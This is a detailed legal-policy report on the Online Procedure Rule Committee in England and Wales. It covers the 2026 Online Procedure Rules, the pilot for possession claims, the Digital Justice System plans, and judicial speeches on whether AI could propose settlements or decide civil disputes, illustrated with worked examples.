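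A lawyer defending the rule could start with the County Courts Act 1984, which gives the County Court, rather than individual judges, the power to hear and decide contract claims. How the court reaches its decisions is arguably a matter of procedure, which the committee controls. The rules already let the court issue judgments that no judge has considered, and it issues more than a million of them a year. The 2022 Act permits electronic disposal and directs the committee to support innovation. Section 19(8) ties electronic determination to steps that the parties take, but it presents this as something the general power "includes", so it need not limit that power.

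Lord Faulks, a former justice minister, read the 2019 bill almost as broadly. According to Legal Futures' *Call for curbs on Lord Chancellor’s power over online rule committee*, he warned that nothing in it would stop a Lord Chancellor from "doing away with oral hearings" or having officials resolve disputes. He was arguing for safeguards, though, and people who want safeguards tend to describe a bill's powers in the broadest terms.

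The case against the rule is that "practice and procedure" normally means how a case proceeds before whoever decides it, and other statutes settle who that is. The 1984 Act lists the judges of the County Court. The Senior Courts Act 1981 reserves the High Court's jurisdiction to judges except where rules give it to a court officer or another person, and an AI is neither. When Parliament wanted rules to move some judicial work to court staff, it passed the 2018 Act, which requires the judiciary to authorise the staff. It was just as careful in the 2022 Act, which limits automatic convictions to minor offences and to defendants who plead guilty and agree to the process. It would be strange if a few general words in the same Act let a committee hand contested civil claims to an AI without conditions.

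Default judgments are weaker support for the rule than they seem. The court can enter one automatically because the defendant's failure to respond decides the outcome. If the owner says the shelves are crooked and the joiner says they are straight, nothing either of them does on a website can settle who is right. Someone or something has to weigh the evidence, which section 19(8) does not mention.

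Courts are also reluctant to let procedural powers change the basic character of a trial. In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), the Supreme Court held that judges could not introduce secret evidence into an ordinary civil trial without an Act of Parliament, and Parliament passed one in 2013. The case is not a direct precedent, because it concerned the courts' own power over their procedure and not a committee's power under a statute, but removing the judge is at least as large a change as admitting secret evidence. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights also guarantees a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, and it would be hard to call an AI "established by law" if only a procedural rule had put it in the judge's place.

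The case against is clearly stronger. The committee could not, by rules alone, have an AI decide a claim that the parties are disputing.

A rule that let an AI propose an outcome would be harder to strike down. The AI could read both sides' papers and propose that the owner pay £3,400, and the proposal could become a judgment unless either side rejected it within 14 days. Formally, the judgment would result from the parties' failure to take a step, as section 19(8) allows, and anyone who objected would get a judge. A court would probably ask whether the parties understood that silence would bind them. So many defendants already ignore claim forms that a great many of these proposals would become judgments without anyone agreeing to them.

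Ministers might also rely on section 28, which lets the Lord Chancellor amend any Act by regulations "in order to facilitate the making of" Online Procedure Rules. Read literally, this could extend to changing who may exercise the County Court's powers. Both Houses would have to approve the regulations but could not normally amend them, and the Lord Chief Justice would have no veto. But judges narrowly interpret powers to amend Acts, and a minister would struggle to persuade them that replacing judges merely made procedural rules easier to write.

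Briggs argued in his 2026 speech that, whatever the law permits, whether AI should replace judges is a "democratic question" for the public to answer, because they use and pay for the courts. He also doubted that procedure rules are the main way to keep AI in civil justice under democratic control. He becomes President of the Supreme Court in January 2027, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Lord Briggs confirmed as the next President of the Supreme Court* (2026), and a challenge to any such rule could reach that court. The committee has not treated the decision as its own. In June 2026 Vos was about to meet the Lord Chancellor, with legislation and AI expected to be on the agenda, and members noted that they needed to understand the government's position before settling parts of their plans.

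## The first Online Procedure Rules and the pre-action plan, 2025 to 2026

While the committee waited to learn what ministers wanted, it wrote rules for online court proceedings and drew up a plan for the pre-action stage. The rules came into force in September 2026 and so far apply to a small group of possession claims. The plan has led to a consultation and the promise of a voluntary code.

### The Digital Justice System

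Vos often said that people in England and Wales have some 15 million civil, family and tribunal disputes a year, though he admitted that this might be only a rough figure. In his speech on the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's page *The Digital Justice System*, he compared that number with the 1,800 full-time judges, which works out at more than 8,000 disputes each. He argued that only digital methods could resolve them all quickly and cheaply.

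The Online Procedure Rule Committee explained its plan in July 2025 in *Inclusion Framework and Pre-Action Model for the Digital Justice System*. The Digital Justice System would connect existing services rather than create a new website. These services include ombudsmen (who deal with complaints against firms in a particular industry), mediation and arbitration websites, sites that offer legal information or advice, and the official portal for injury claims, which already handles hundreds of thousands of cases a year. The courts' own online services would form the last part of the network. Research by the committee and the Ministry of Justice had found that most people's biggest difficulty was working out which of these services to use.

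The joiner with the unpaid invoice might start at a legal information site, which explains what a customer owes for work that may be faulty and makes clear that this is general information. The site refers the joiner to an advice service, which checks for conflicts of interest and suggests a next step to suit the dispute and the joiner's budget. Most ombudsmen would not take a dispute between two small businesses about shelves, so the next step is probably an online mediation service. There the joiner and the café owner are expected to share information, identify what they agree on and try to narrow their differences. If they do not settle, the service sends the information to the court's system, so the joiner does not have to enter it again.

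For this to work, services would have to publish procedures for referring people to other services and record information in compatible formats. The draft pre-action model set out these standards, along with duties to be impartial, protect confidential information and run a complaints procedure. The draft inclusion framework asked providers to write for a reading age of 9 to 11, offer help by telephone or in person, and publish data on which groups of users give up and at what point. The committee acknowledged that some private providers might drop out if meeting the standards cost too much.

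### AI before court

The committee wanted the model to encourage people to use AI to identify legal problems, get advice and resolve disputes. The committee did not describe an AI that proposes settlements, but the model would cover one. If the mediation service's software read both sides' messages and suggested that the café owner pay £3,400, the service would have to publish information about how it used and tested the AI. A person would have to oversee any decision with legal consequences, and the user would have to be able to ask for a human review.

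It is unclear whether this last standard would apply to the suggested £3,400. The provider could reasonably argue that a suggestion is not a decision, because it binds nobody until both sides accept it. But the 2022 Act allows the committee to let judges count it against the café owner if he ignored the figure, and if the committee did so, the figure would have a legal consequence for him. The draft also left open who would carry out the review and when. A provider might comply by having a member of its own staff look at complaints, which is much less than most people would expect from a right to human review.

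The draft also did not specify whether an AI's rejected proposal could reach the judge. Mediators normally keep offers confidential so that people can make them without weakening their case. Under the model, users and providers were to respect confidentiality, but providers were also to set up a system for sending data to the court "if requested or ordered". A judge who saw the £3,400 proposal before hearing the evidence might find it hard to ignore.

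The same document listed "human fallback and override" among the safeguards that should support the committee's rules for court proceedings, but did not explain the phrase. Because the passage is about making procedure clear and accessible, the committee may have meant only that users who get stuck on a website should be able to reach a person.

### The responses

Vos launched the document at the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, on 16 July 2025. He told the audience that the committee had not at first been allowed to call it a consultation, but that he had then found it described as one on the government's website (Vos, 2025, *Launch of Public Engagement Document*).

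The Online Procedure Rule Committee received 47 responses from members of the public, advice organisations, service providers, ombudsmen, lawyers' bodies and judges, according to its *Digital justice system* page. Respondents broadly supported the aims, but some wanted stronger rules to make services inclusive and others wanted lighter regulation. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Inclusion Framework and Pre-action Model for the Digital Justice System* (2025) called for stronger guidance on AI and data collection and a clearer definition of "provider". Resolution's *Inclusion Framework and Pre-Action Model for the Digital Justice System*, a response from family lawyers, welcomed the promise of non-digital and assisted routes.

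It was unclear from the start how far the standards would bind anyone. Legal Futures' *OPRC consults on inclusion framework and pre-action model* reported that they would not be compulsory for private providers, but that compliance might later become a condition of winning public contracts, appearing on official lists or connecting to the courts' systems. Birss went further at the launch, where the Law Gazette quoted him as saying that a data standard "will become mandatory".

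The committee discussed the responses on 20 October 2025 at its first open meeting. According to the Online Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes of meeting on 20 October 2025* (2025), members preferred voluntary standards for the time being because the network was large and complex. They had too few resources to finish both drafts at once and unanimously put the inclusion framework first. In November the committee paused work on the pre-action model until the new year, and in January 2026 members still intended to return to it only after other work was complete.

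Someone at the open meeting asked what the committee had learned from online courts in countries such as Canada and Singapore. Vos replied that the English and Welsh plan was more ambitious, because it would link many public and private providers instead of creating one central platform. The plan is also harder to carry out, because the committee depends on companies and charities that may see little reason to change their websites, whereas British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal controls its own.

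### The Code of Practice

By June 2026 the pre-action model had become the "Early Resolution Model", and the Online Procedure Rule Committee was considering how providers might certify their own compliance. Members wanted people to be able to recognise reliable services but were less sure how to arrange this, because a list or accreditation scheme could look like a government recommendation. They also agreed that a public statement about the plan should accurately describe its current constraints while keeping the committee's ambition.

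The Online Procedure Rule Committee's *Statement on future priorities and next steps* (2026), published on 30 July, made a voluntary Code of Practice the immediate priority. The Code will contain standards for inclusion, for technology and data, and for the responsible and ethical use of AI. The committee hopes that every provider in the Digital Justice System, including those that help people settle disputes early, will follow it.

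The committee has not announced what the AI standards will be. The July 2025 draft is the best guide, and its standard on human oversight would be the most important to keep. The committee plans to publish the Code with its formal response to the 2025 consultation, which it originally promised for early 2026. Neither appears to have come out by early December.

A voluntary code can still change how companies behave if they gain something by following it. The most valuable thing the courts could offer is a direct connection to their systems, which would let a mediation company send a case it couldn't settle straight to court. In June the committee was still saying that this connection would come "in due course". For now, a company that ignored the Code would lose little except the chance to advertise its compliance.

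### The Online Procedure Rules 2026

The committee published draft rules for court proceedings on 4 December 2025 and asked for comments by 15 January 2026. The Online Procedure Rule Committee's *The Online Procedure (Core Rules and Pilot Schemes) Rules 2026 consultation* (2025) describes three parts:

1. Principles that govern all online proceedings.
2. Core rules, which the committee wrote so that they could apply in civil courts, family courts and tribunals alike.
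3. Additional rules for particular kinds of case. In the draft this part only referred users to a practice direction on possession claims.

The committee put the detail in a practice direction so that it could change the procedure while HMCTS was still introducing the possession service. Pilot practice directions have lasted for years in the past, as the one for electronic filing did, but the committee intends to move the detail into Part 3 and drop this one once the service is fully running.

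Every set of English procedure rules has an overriding objective, a general aim that judges must pursue when they apply the other rules. *Online Procedure Rules positive first step for a digital justice system*, in Today's Wills and Probate, quotes the draft objective for the online rules, which was to promote access to justice "by enabling disputes to be resolved by digital means", quickly, efficiently, fairly and at proportionate cost. It applied to disputes "before or after the start of legal proceedings", which connected the rules to the pre-action plan.

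In April 2026, after Sir James Dingemans, the Senior President of Tribunals, sent comments on the rule, the committee agreed to replace "by digital means" with "using digital means". The Online Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes of meeting on 27 April 2026* (2026) record that members wanted to avoid suggesting that technology, rather than judges, resolves disputes.

This is the closest the committee seems to have come to addressing machine-made decisions in the Rules. Neither its consultation document nor Forbes Solicitors' *Online Procedure Rules 2026* (2026), a detailed summary for landlords of the final version, mentions AI. The new wording is good evidence of what the members intended, but it does not prohibit anything. A court interpreting the rule would look mainly at its text, and "using digital means" could describe a video hearing or an AI's judgment equally well. The stronger obstacle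 to AI decisions is still that rules alone probably cannot authorise them.

According to Forbes Solicitors' summary of the Online Procedure Rules, judges, and in some cases authorised staff, can encourage settlement, shorten or extend deadlines, hold remote hearings, and dismiss issues or whole claims without a full hearing where appropriate. The summary does not specify which of these powers staff may use. The parties must cooperate, narrow the issues early and act in good faith. The firm thinks the explicit duty of good faith goes further than the Civil Procedure Rules.

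The Rules also require HMCTS to provide guidance in plain English, help people who struggle with computers and keep non-digital options available. A failure of the digital system should not disadvantage any party. If a case does not suit the online process, the court can order it to continue under the traditional rules.

In April Sarah Stephens, the member for the advice sector, asked whether it was enough to require that online proceedings be "usable by all". Vos thought the wording clear and robust, and the others agreed to keep it. Gerard Boyers, the technology member, pointed out that another rule provides for people who cannot use the digital service. He was told that the two rules should be read together. This makes sense if HMCTS treats usability for all as the goal and the other rule as a backup. Members noted that non-digital routes should not become the default.

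The committee signed the Rules on 17 June under a new title, the Online Procedure (Rules and Practice Directions) Rules 2026. According to the UK Parliament's *Online Procedure (Rules and Practice Directions) Rules 2026 Work package* (2026) page, ministers laid the Rules before Parliament on 26 June, and they came into force on 7 September. Either House could have annulled them until 12 September, but neither did. A Lords committee that examines such legislation made no comment, and a joint committee of both Houses did not draw the Rules to Parliament's attention.

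### One landlord's claim

The Rules need a practice direction to work, and the Online Procedure Rule Committee published a draft on 26 August. Its *Draft practice direction for possession proceedings published* (2026) limits the first phase to claims by registered social landlords in England and community landlords in Wales. The property must be in a postcode area served by the court in Bradford, Caernarfon, Huddersfield or Wandsworth. Propertymark's *Digital possession service set for phased launch in September 2026*, written for letting agents, adds that the first phase excludes claims against trespassers and "accelerated" claims, in which a landlord can get an order without a hearing.

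The table shows how the draft practice direction would apply to a hypothetical claim by a Bradford housing association against a tenant who owes £2,900 in rent on a flat. Where the draft doesn't cover a step, the table uses the ordinary rules.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The association warns the tenant that it intends to seek possession | The association |
| Claim | The association completes the online form, uploads the tenancy agreement, notice and rent statement, pays the fee and signs a statement that the facts are true | Nobody considers the merits yet |
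| Hearing date | The service fixes the first hearing automatically | Software, within set limits |
| Response | The court sends the claim to the tenant, who can reply online or, without a lawyer, on paper | The tenant |
| Corrections | The association needs the court's permission to change the claim | A judge, or possibly authorised staff |
| Preparation | The court can change the timetable, encourage settlement or take the case out of the online system | A judge, or possibly authorised staff |
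| Arrears | The association confirms the current debt within a day of the hearing | Nobody; without an update, the original figure stands |
| Hearing | The court hears both sides and decides whether the tenant must leave | A judge |
| Appeal | The loser asks for permission to appeal under the Civil Procedure Rules | A judge |
| Eviction | If the tenant does not leave, the association asks for a warrant for bailiffs | Court staff, or a judge if the tenant applies to stop it |

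The software sets only the hearing date, and a judge decides whether the tenant keeps the flat. On the grounds that social landlords commonly use for rent arrears, the judge must consider whether it is reasonable to order possession, and can suspend the order as long as the tenant keeps up agreed payments. The reasons for the debt therefore matter as well as its size. A rent statement shows that the tenant missed four payments, but not that a benefit claim was delayed or that the tenant's hours at work have just gone up.

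Under the draft, the first hearing must take place between 28 days and eight weeks after the claim starts, and at least 21 days after the court treats the tenant as having received the papers. If the association started its claim on Monday 5 October, the hearing would have to fall between 2 and 30 November. Papers sent by post count as delivered after four days, so if the court took ten days to post them, the earliest possible date would be a week later, on 9 November.

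Automatic listing will probably not get cases heard considerably faster than many courts now manage, although Excello Law's *Possession Claims Are Going Digital* expects that it will. Part 55 of the Civil Procedure Rules already contains the same three periods, with eight weeks as the standard maximum. Courts that miss it usually do so because they lack judges, staff or rooms, which listing software does not provide.

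The firm's other points are more convincing. The landlord must have all its evidence ready at the start because it cannot add to the claim later without permission. This helps the tenant, since the case at the hearing should be the one in the papers. The tenant's own position depends more on the paper forms. HMCTS staff told the committee in November 2025 that the existing forms gave less guidance and collected less information than the website, which could put people who use them at a disadvantage. Members agreed to new forms, but not to copies of every online screen, which would have made the forms very complicated.

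The committee had also required HMCTS to let anyone see how the service works without bringing or defending a claim. In June 2026, HMCTS showed a prototype that explains each step and why the service asks for the information. It was reluctant to offer a full working copy because people might mistake it for the real service. The Online Procedure Rule Committee's *Online Procedure Rules* (2026) page, published on 1 September, offers descriptions of the screens for people who use assistive technology.

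The possession service was due to open later in September. HMCTS does not appear to have published any results from the four courts since then, such as how long tenants waited for a hearing or how many replied online.

### Support, doubts and the committee's answers

The Law Society supported the draft Rules as a simple and positive first step. Its president, Mark Evans, warned that simplicity must not make the Rules less clear. He thought established practice could be lost and people without lawyers might not understand their obligations. In his view, the Rules had to specify who was responsible for each duty. The Law Society's *Online Procedure (Core Rules and Pilot Schemes) Rules 2026 consultation* (2026) also asked for closer alignment with existing rules.

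The Online Procedure Rule Committee received 23 responses to the draft, and its *Minutes of meeting on 19 January 2026* (2026) describe them as broadly constructive. Several respondents raised the same problem as Evans, the way the Rules framed powers and duties, and some asked whether policy statements belonged in procedural rules. In February the committee discussed how far the Rules should impose duties on bodies that are not parties to a case, above all HMCTS. HMCTS officials asked to meet the drafting lawyers to make sure that new duties would not conflict with its existing ones. In April they still had questions, including some about the publication of technical standards, but the committee approved the Rules without waiting for the answers. The final version gives HMCTS duties, which is part of what the Law Society wanted.

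In March 2026 the committee refused to apply the Civil Procedure Rules automatically wherever the new Rules are silent, according to Gatehouse Chambers' *Change is coming to an (online) County Court (probably not) near you* (2026), an article by the barrister Adam Smith-Roberts. The committee reasoned that users would then have to work out which old rules applied. It prefers to name the specific old rules that still matter, and wants them eventually to stop applying to online cases. In the meantime, landlords must follow both sets of rules. Excello Law lists costs, expert evidence and disclosure of documents among the subjects the old rules still govern.

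Kitzinger (2026), who responded for a project that helps the public observe Court of Protection hearings, objected that the draft dealt with open justice in only one line, about "allowing reasonable public access". She wanted the Rules to state that moving a case online can never justify giving the public less access than before, and that access should cover the process as well as the result. The committee's minutes for April and June record no discussion of her proposal. Boyers had told the open meeting in October 2025 that public access to data on digital claims platforms was outside the committee's formal scope. Kitzinger's concern would become more pressing if courts used AI to decide cases, because observers could not follow how software assessed the evidence in the way they can watch a judge question a witness.

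Smith-Roberts doubted that possession was the right place to start. The Rules aim at early settlement, but possession claims are often impossible to settle. If a tenant agrees to leave, the council may treat them as intentionally homeless, and they can lose help with housing as a result. Many tenants therefore prefer to have a judge make the order. They would resist settlements proposed by an AI for the same reason, even if the figures were sensible.

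He also questioned whether a new case management system would help much without more court staff to run it. The programme appeared to be funded only until April 2027, but HMCTS planned to finish introducing the service that summer. These are questions for the government, which pays for the service, rather than for the committee that writes the rules. Evans made a similar point when the Rules came into force, according to New Law Journal's *Possession rules move online* (2026). He called them the beginning of a gradual change that should make disputes simpler to resolve, but said technology was no substitute for investment in the justice system.

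In November 2025 Vos warned that earlier reforms had produced fragmented services because teams built them separately on the same platform. Committee members wanted a single service for possession claims and housing tribunal cases, but by February 2026 HMCTS seemed to be building two. Members said they were dissatisfied, then agreed to write rules for both if necessary.

### Money, damages and employment claims

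At the open meeting, Brett Dixon, the solicitor on the committee, said he expected its powers to grow in 2026 to cover money claims, damages claims and employment tribunals. By January, Sackman had approved work on the necessary regulations, and officials expected them to come into force in August if Parliament's timetable allowed. The committee agreed to set up a joint working group with the Civil Procedure Rule Committee so that new rules could replace the pilot practice directions for the online money and damages services.

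The members wanted power over "all proceedings in relation to employment claims", but the Lord Chancellor still makes the rules for the Employment Appeal Tribunal, because the committee that writes most tribunal rules does not have the resources to take on that work. Officials set out to find a solution.

August passed, and ministers do not appear to have laid the regulations. The old arrangements continued, and the Ministry of Justice's *194th Update* shows that Vos and Sackman approved further changes to both pilot practice directions in May 2026. The committee has not yet used all its existing powers. It has been able to make rules for financial disputes between divorcing couples since April 2025, but it put that work on hold to concentrate on possession. In January 2026 it asked Lord Justice Baker, a Court of Appeal judge, to work out what such rules would involve.

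## The first suggestions that AI could decide disputes, 2021 to 2024

None of the committee's rules lets AI decide a case. The suggestion that it could came from speeches, mostly by Vos, who had at first rejected the idea. In October 2018, when he was Chancellor of the High Court, he told a conference of lawyers in Rome that there was "no reason whatever why decision-making should be undertaken by machines". He argued in *The tech revolution* (2018) that people would trust neither a machine that decided alone nor a judge who ignored the available data, so machines should prepare the information and a human should decide.

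Lord Burnett, then Lord Chief Justice, took much the same view. According to Legal Futures' *Lord Chief Justice hails potential of big data and AI*, he was enthusiastic about software that predicts case outcomes, because it would encourage people to settle, but he doubted that robots would replace judges.

A year after the Rome speech, Vos no longer objected in principle to machines making decisions. In *20 Years of the Civil Procedure Rules* (2019), he told solicitors that this might in time be feasible, but "we are not at that stage now".

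### Software that suggests settlements

In a lecture at Harvard Law School in December 2020, a month before he became Master of the Rolls, Vos praised eBay, as Susskind's group had in 2015, and said that AI resolved the small disputes there. Nic Madge, a former judge, responded in *The future of civil justice* for the Legal Action Group, a charity that campaigns for access to justice. He agreed that the system needed fundamental reform and thought algorithms could probably reproduce some judicial reasoning in time. But he asked how an algorithm would decide whether it was reasonable to evict a family, or how one that had learned from past cases would deal with a new kind of case. He wrote that anyone who had worked with litigants in person had seen claims that looked hopeless on paper become compelling once the person explained them aloud.

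In May 2021, Vos said in *London International Disputes Week 2021* (2021) that online systems could use AI to suggest resolutions but "not, of course, to determine outcomes". He also thought lawyers paid too much attention to judges' decisions, because so few disputes reach a judge.

In a Dublin lecture that Guise's *Seven speeches* dates to 28 October 2021, Vos gave the example of a seller who claims €1,000 and a buyer who replies that only half the goods arrived. According to Legal Futures' *AI-powered bots could resolve simple disputes, says MR*, he imagined a bot that would pop up and suggest that the buyer pay for the goods they accept were delivered. If that failed, a judge giving directions could suggest a settlement, and after that a human mediator could try. He thought a suggestion would do no harm if the parties turned it down.

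The example is not entirely neutral, because the bot proposes the buyer's own figure without finding out how much arrived. A seller who delivered everything would lose €500 by accepting. Many sellers would still accept, because €500 now may be worth more to them than a year's wait for a hearing. That is a reason to offer such settlements, but people's acceptance of them shows only what they will put up with to avoid delay.

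### The lecture of March 2022

On 17 March 2022, Vos gave an online lecture to the Society for Computers and Law, *The Future for Dispute Resolution* (2022), in which he appears to have said for the first time that AI might decide disputes. This was eight months before ChatGPT came out.

Vos expected that by 2040 "AI driven portals" would settle most small online purchase disputes very quickly and give "a rough and ready resolution". Many lawyers were asking whether the public would still have confidence in justice if AI made judicial decisions. Vos answered that it would, if people understood which decisions a machine was making and could question an AI's decision before a human judge.

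Vos's answer covered judicial decisions in general, but his only example from the courts was extending a time limit by a few days. He saw no reason why the system should not make such "very minor decisions" at first. He did not propose in the lecture that AI should decide a dispute such as whether a café owner owes a joiner £4,200. Legal Futures' *Vos: People with small claims want speed more than justice* nevertheless reported that he predicted parties would become comfortable with AI deciding their cases, which is a fair reading of his answer on public confidence.

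Vos gave three reasons for expecting the change, the most practical of which was speed. He argued that an online process moves only as fast as its slowest part, the human one, and that people who get everything else instantly on their phones will not keep accepting delay.

Vos also claimed that people with small claims often want a quick, free result "without much caring whether the outcome is robust and dependable". He had made the same point in Berlin three years earlier, in *LawTech, Smart Contracts and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where he compared a consumer in a €100 dispute with a company in a €50 million one. This is plausible for €100, but much less so for the larger claims on the small claims track. Madge had pointed out that £3,900 was more than a year's income for someone on income support. The joiner is claiming £4,200 and would presumably care a good deal whether the outcome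 was right. Vos cited no research on what claimants want.

His third reason was that disputes about facts would almost disappear from civil cases. By 2040 cars, phones and payment systems would record most of what people did, and blockchains (shared digital records that are very hard to alter) would store the data. Injury claims would no longer involve arguments about skid marks, and the parties would mainly argue about how much compensation to pay. If that happened, judges would only have to apply the law to agreed facts, and it is much easier to imagine a machine doing that.

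This has not happened so far. By April 2023 Vos himself had observed that businesses were adopting blockchain more slowly than people had predicted. Even perfect records would leave many ordinary disputes unresolved. For example, a photograph can show that a shelf slopes, but not whether the joiner warned the owner that the wall was crooked or the owner said it did not matter.

For the rest of 2022 Vos mostly returned to the subject of settlements. In June he spoke of algorithms suggesting how to resolve interim issues "or even the ultimate dispute", as Legal Futures' *Vos: Online justice will make compulsory mediation debate moot* reported. In Sydney in October, at a meeting of judges from commercial courts around the world, he said AI could find relevant precedents, make sense of large amounts of data and suggest how to resolve issues as they came up during a case. He quoted these remarks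 in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), in case his audience thought he had changed his mind since generative AI arrived. He had held most of his views before ChatGPT, and they had changed more between 2018 and 2022.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 19 April 2023, in his McNair Lecture at Lincoln's Inn, *The future of London as a pre-eminent dispute resolution centre* (2023), Vos told lawyers that AI might become more capable than humans. The speed of progress had impressed him, because an earlier version of ChatGPT had scored in the bottom 10% in the American bar exam and the latest had scored in the top 10%.

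His proposal had hardly changed. Legal Futures' *AI to revolutionise work of both lawyers and judges, says MR* quotes him as saying that AI "may, at some stage, be used to take some – at first, very minor – decisions". The parties would have to know which decisions came from judges and which from machines, and always be able to appeal to a human judge. These are the two conditions of 2022 in slightly firmer words, since an appeal is more definite than an "ability to question" a decision. He also said that machines should probably never decide intensely personal matters such as the welfare of children, because people were unlikely ever to accept it.

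Vos repeated the prediction at a law and technology conference that June, and the general press reported it. Montgomery (2023), in *AI machines 'could soon make legally binding decisions' in UK*, reported for GB News that this might happen soon, although he quoted Vos as saying "at some stage".

In December 2023 the judiciary issued its first guidance to judges on using AI, which treated it as an aid to judges and not a replacement for them. Vos likewise spoke of AI as an aid in Manchester in March 2024, when he said judges could use it for "summarising complex material", according to New Law Journal's *Judges must get to grips with AI* (2024). In a speech to a conference on online dispute resolution in April 2025, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, he said that a year earlier he had been "frightened even to suggest" that AI might help to make decisions. He had suggested it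 at least twice by then, in lectures in 2022 and 2023, though he may have meant that he had kept his suggestions modest.

### The Blackstone Lecture

Vos's Blackstone Lecture at Pembroke College, Oxford, on 27 November 2024, *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, was his fullest account of which decisions AI might make. He described a spectrum of human tasks and decisions that machines can or soon will take over or help with.

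He put "broadly mechanical" decisions at the left-hand end, such as the amount of a pension or benefit, or damages and lost earnings after an injury. He thought people might become fairly relaxed about machines making these decisions, because the algorithms would be fairly transparent. He also thought machines would save a great deal of time and money, and that a right of appeal to a human judge would probably add to people's confidence.

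He put more complex legal advice and judgments in the middle. For these, he was less concerned with whether AI should decide than with whether anyone could check its work. If an AI can write a judgment in minutes and a judge needs days or weeks to verify it, the judge may have to accept what "the AI or maybe two AIs" have concluded. Litigants may not want to wait months for a judge to decide without AI.

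Vos thought the decisions least suitable for machines were those that depend on human empathy. His examples were whether to take a child from its parents, whether to switch off a life support machine, whether provocation makes a murder less serious, and how far emotional circumstances should reduce a sentence. He said most people would find it inconceivable for a machine to make these decisions, "or perhaps even" to assist with them.

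His reason was empathy, which he said machines lack and cannot easily learn to imitate "at the moment at least". Later in the lecture he predicted that AI would fairly soon handle even tasks involving empathy at least as reliably as humans. If he is right, the argument for keeping humans in these cases has to be that people are entitled to have another person make the decision, whether or not humans are better at it. This was roughly his position by the end of the lecture. He suggested a debate about a new right to human consideration in such cases, and warned that existing rules would achieve little if officials could just sign off a machine's list of decisions.

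The spectrum also leaves out disputes about what happened. In *The Law Society's Inaugural Lecture on the Future of Law* (2018), Vos gave two examples of decisions that would need a machine to think like a human. One was which parent should have custody of a child, and the other was what had happened at a business meeting whose participants disagreed about it. Six years later, he still placed the child's case at the far end of the spectrum but no longer included the meeting. A dispute like the joiner's is neither mechanical nor especially emotional, and its legal question is simple. It is hard because someone has to decide which of two conflicting accounts to believe. Vos may have left out such cases because he expected better records to make them rare.

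Possession claims are also missing, although in March 2022 he had singled them out as a case where a family may lose its home. The arrears can be calculated, but deciding whether eviction is reasonable seems to call for some empathy. Even benefits decisions involve both calculation and judgement. Fixed rates determine the weekly amount of a disability benefit, but somebody first has to decide how far the claimant can walk.

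Vos accepted most of this. He said it was hard to draw a simple line on the spectrum, or to be sure that empathy was the only thing people would want to reserve for humans.

### His three tests

Vos said three factors should determine where on the spectrum it may be acceptable for AI to advise or decide: people's confidence in the technology, the higher cost of using humans, and ethics or fundamental rights.

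He argued that people already have some confidence in algorithms, since they use social media and let government departments calculate their taxes and benefits by computer. They believe, he said, that they will generally be treated fairly and can go to an independent court if not. He also said that ordinary people are often unaware of the algorithms that affect them. Someone who does not know that a computer worked out their pension has not shown confidence in it. And if people's confidence depends on being able to go to a judge, it is weak evidence that they would trust a machine in the judge's place.

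Cost is an odd test of what is acceptable. The high cost of human work explains why courts and governments will want to use AI, and a cheap decision may be better than one that people cannot afford, as many now find. But Vos mostly discussed the danger that cost would leave no choice. Once AI was good enough, he warned, lawyers and judges would lack the resources to challenge its answers, whatever the law required of them. Cost therefore favours machines across the whole spectrum and gives no guidance on where their use ought to stop.

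That leaves ethics as the main consideration, and Vos mainly asked questions about it. He thought people would want to choose which decisions to leave to machines and would not want machines to make all of them. He said he could not tell which decisions should go to machines and which to people. He did not expect existing human rights law to settle the question. He doubted that Article 6 would protect human decision-making, because AI might one day be demonstrably fair and impartial.

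The tests are more useful as questions about a particular kind of case than as a way to place every case on a spectrum. Vos's usual example for the left-hand end of the spectrum has been personal injury damages. He used it again in August 2026, when he said machine decisions might start with "largely algorithmic" questions such as damages for injury or medical negligence.

### A whiplash claim

Whiplash ought to be the strongest case for Vos's view, because a tariff already fixes many of the awards. Under the Civil Liability Act 2018, people who suffer whiplash in a car accident receive a fixed sum for their pain and suffering if the injury lasts no more than two years. The sum depends on how long the injury lasts and whether the person also has a minor psychological injury. The lowest award in the Whiplash Injury Regulations 2021 was £240, and the Lord Chancellor raised the figures by about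 15% for accidents from 31 May 2025. The tariff does not cover pedestrians, whom Vos used in the Blackstone Lecture as an example of people who might be disappointed by a low award from a machine.

Suppose one driver runs into the back of another's car in January 2026 and admits fault. The other driver's neck hurts for eight months. For a whiplash injury lasting more than six and up to nine months, with no psychological injury, the tariff amount is £965. Software can look that up without AI, and anyone can check the answer.

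If the driver's knees also hit the dashboard and hurt for five months, the tariff does not cover the knee injury. A judge has to value it in the traditional way, by comparing it with past awards and with the Judicial College Guidelines, a book that gives a range of sums for each type of injury. But the neck and knee injuries may have caused some of the same suffering. If the driver gave up running for the spring because of both, paying in full for each would compensate the driver twice for that loss.

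The courts disagreed about how to deal with this until the Supreme Court settled it in *Hassam v Rabot* in March 2024. The judge must:

1. find the tariff sum for the whiplash;
2. value the other injury on ordinary principles;
3. add the two sums;
4. step back and consider whether the total pays twice for the same suffering, and if so adjust it, even if only on a rough and ready basis.

Any deduction comes out of the ordinary damages, because Parliament has fixed the tariff sum. The final award also cannot be less than the damages for the other injury alone.

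This example values the driver's knee injuries at £2,500, the amount the trial judge in *Hassam v Rabot* allowed one of the claimants for knee injuries that lasted four or five months. If the judge thinks £500 is a fair deduction, the claim works out as follows.

| Step | Result | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Decide how long the whiplash lasted | 8 months | Judgment, if anyone disputes the medical report |
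| Find the tariff sum | £965 | Looking it up |
| Value the knee injuries | £2,500 | Judgment |
| Add the two | £3,465 | Arithmetic |
| Allow for suffering that both sums cover | £500 off | Judgment |
| Check the total against the knees alone | £2,965, so above the £2,500 minimum | Arithmetic |

The rule does not determine the figure of £500. A judge who thought the two injuries had affected quite different parts of the driver's life might deduct nothing, and one who thought they had overlapped almost completely might deduct nearly £965. The total could therefore be anywhere from £2,500 to £3,465 on the same facts and the same valuation of the knees. That valuation could also easily vary by several hundred pounds.

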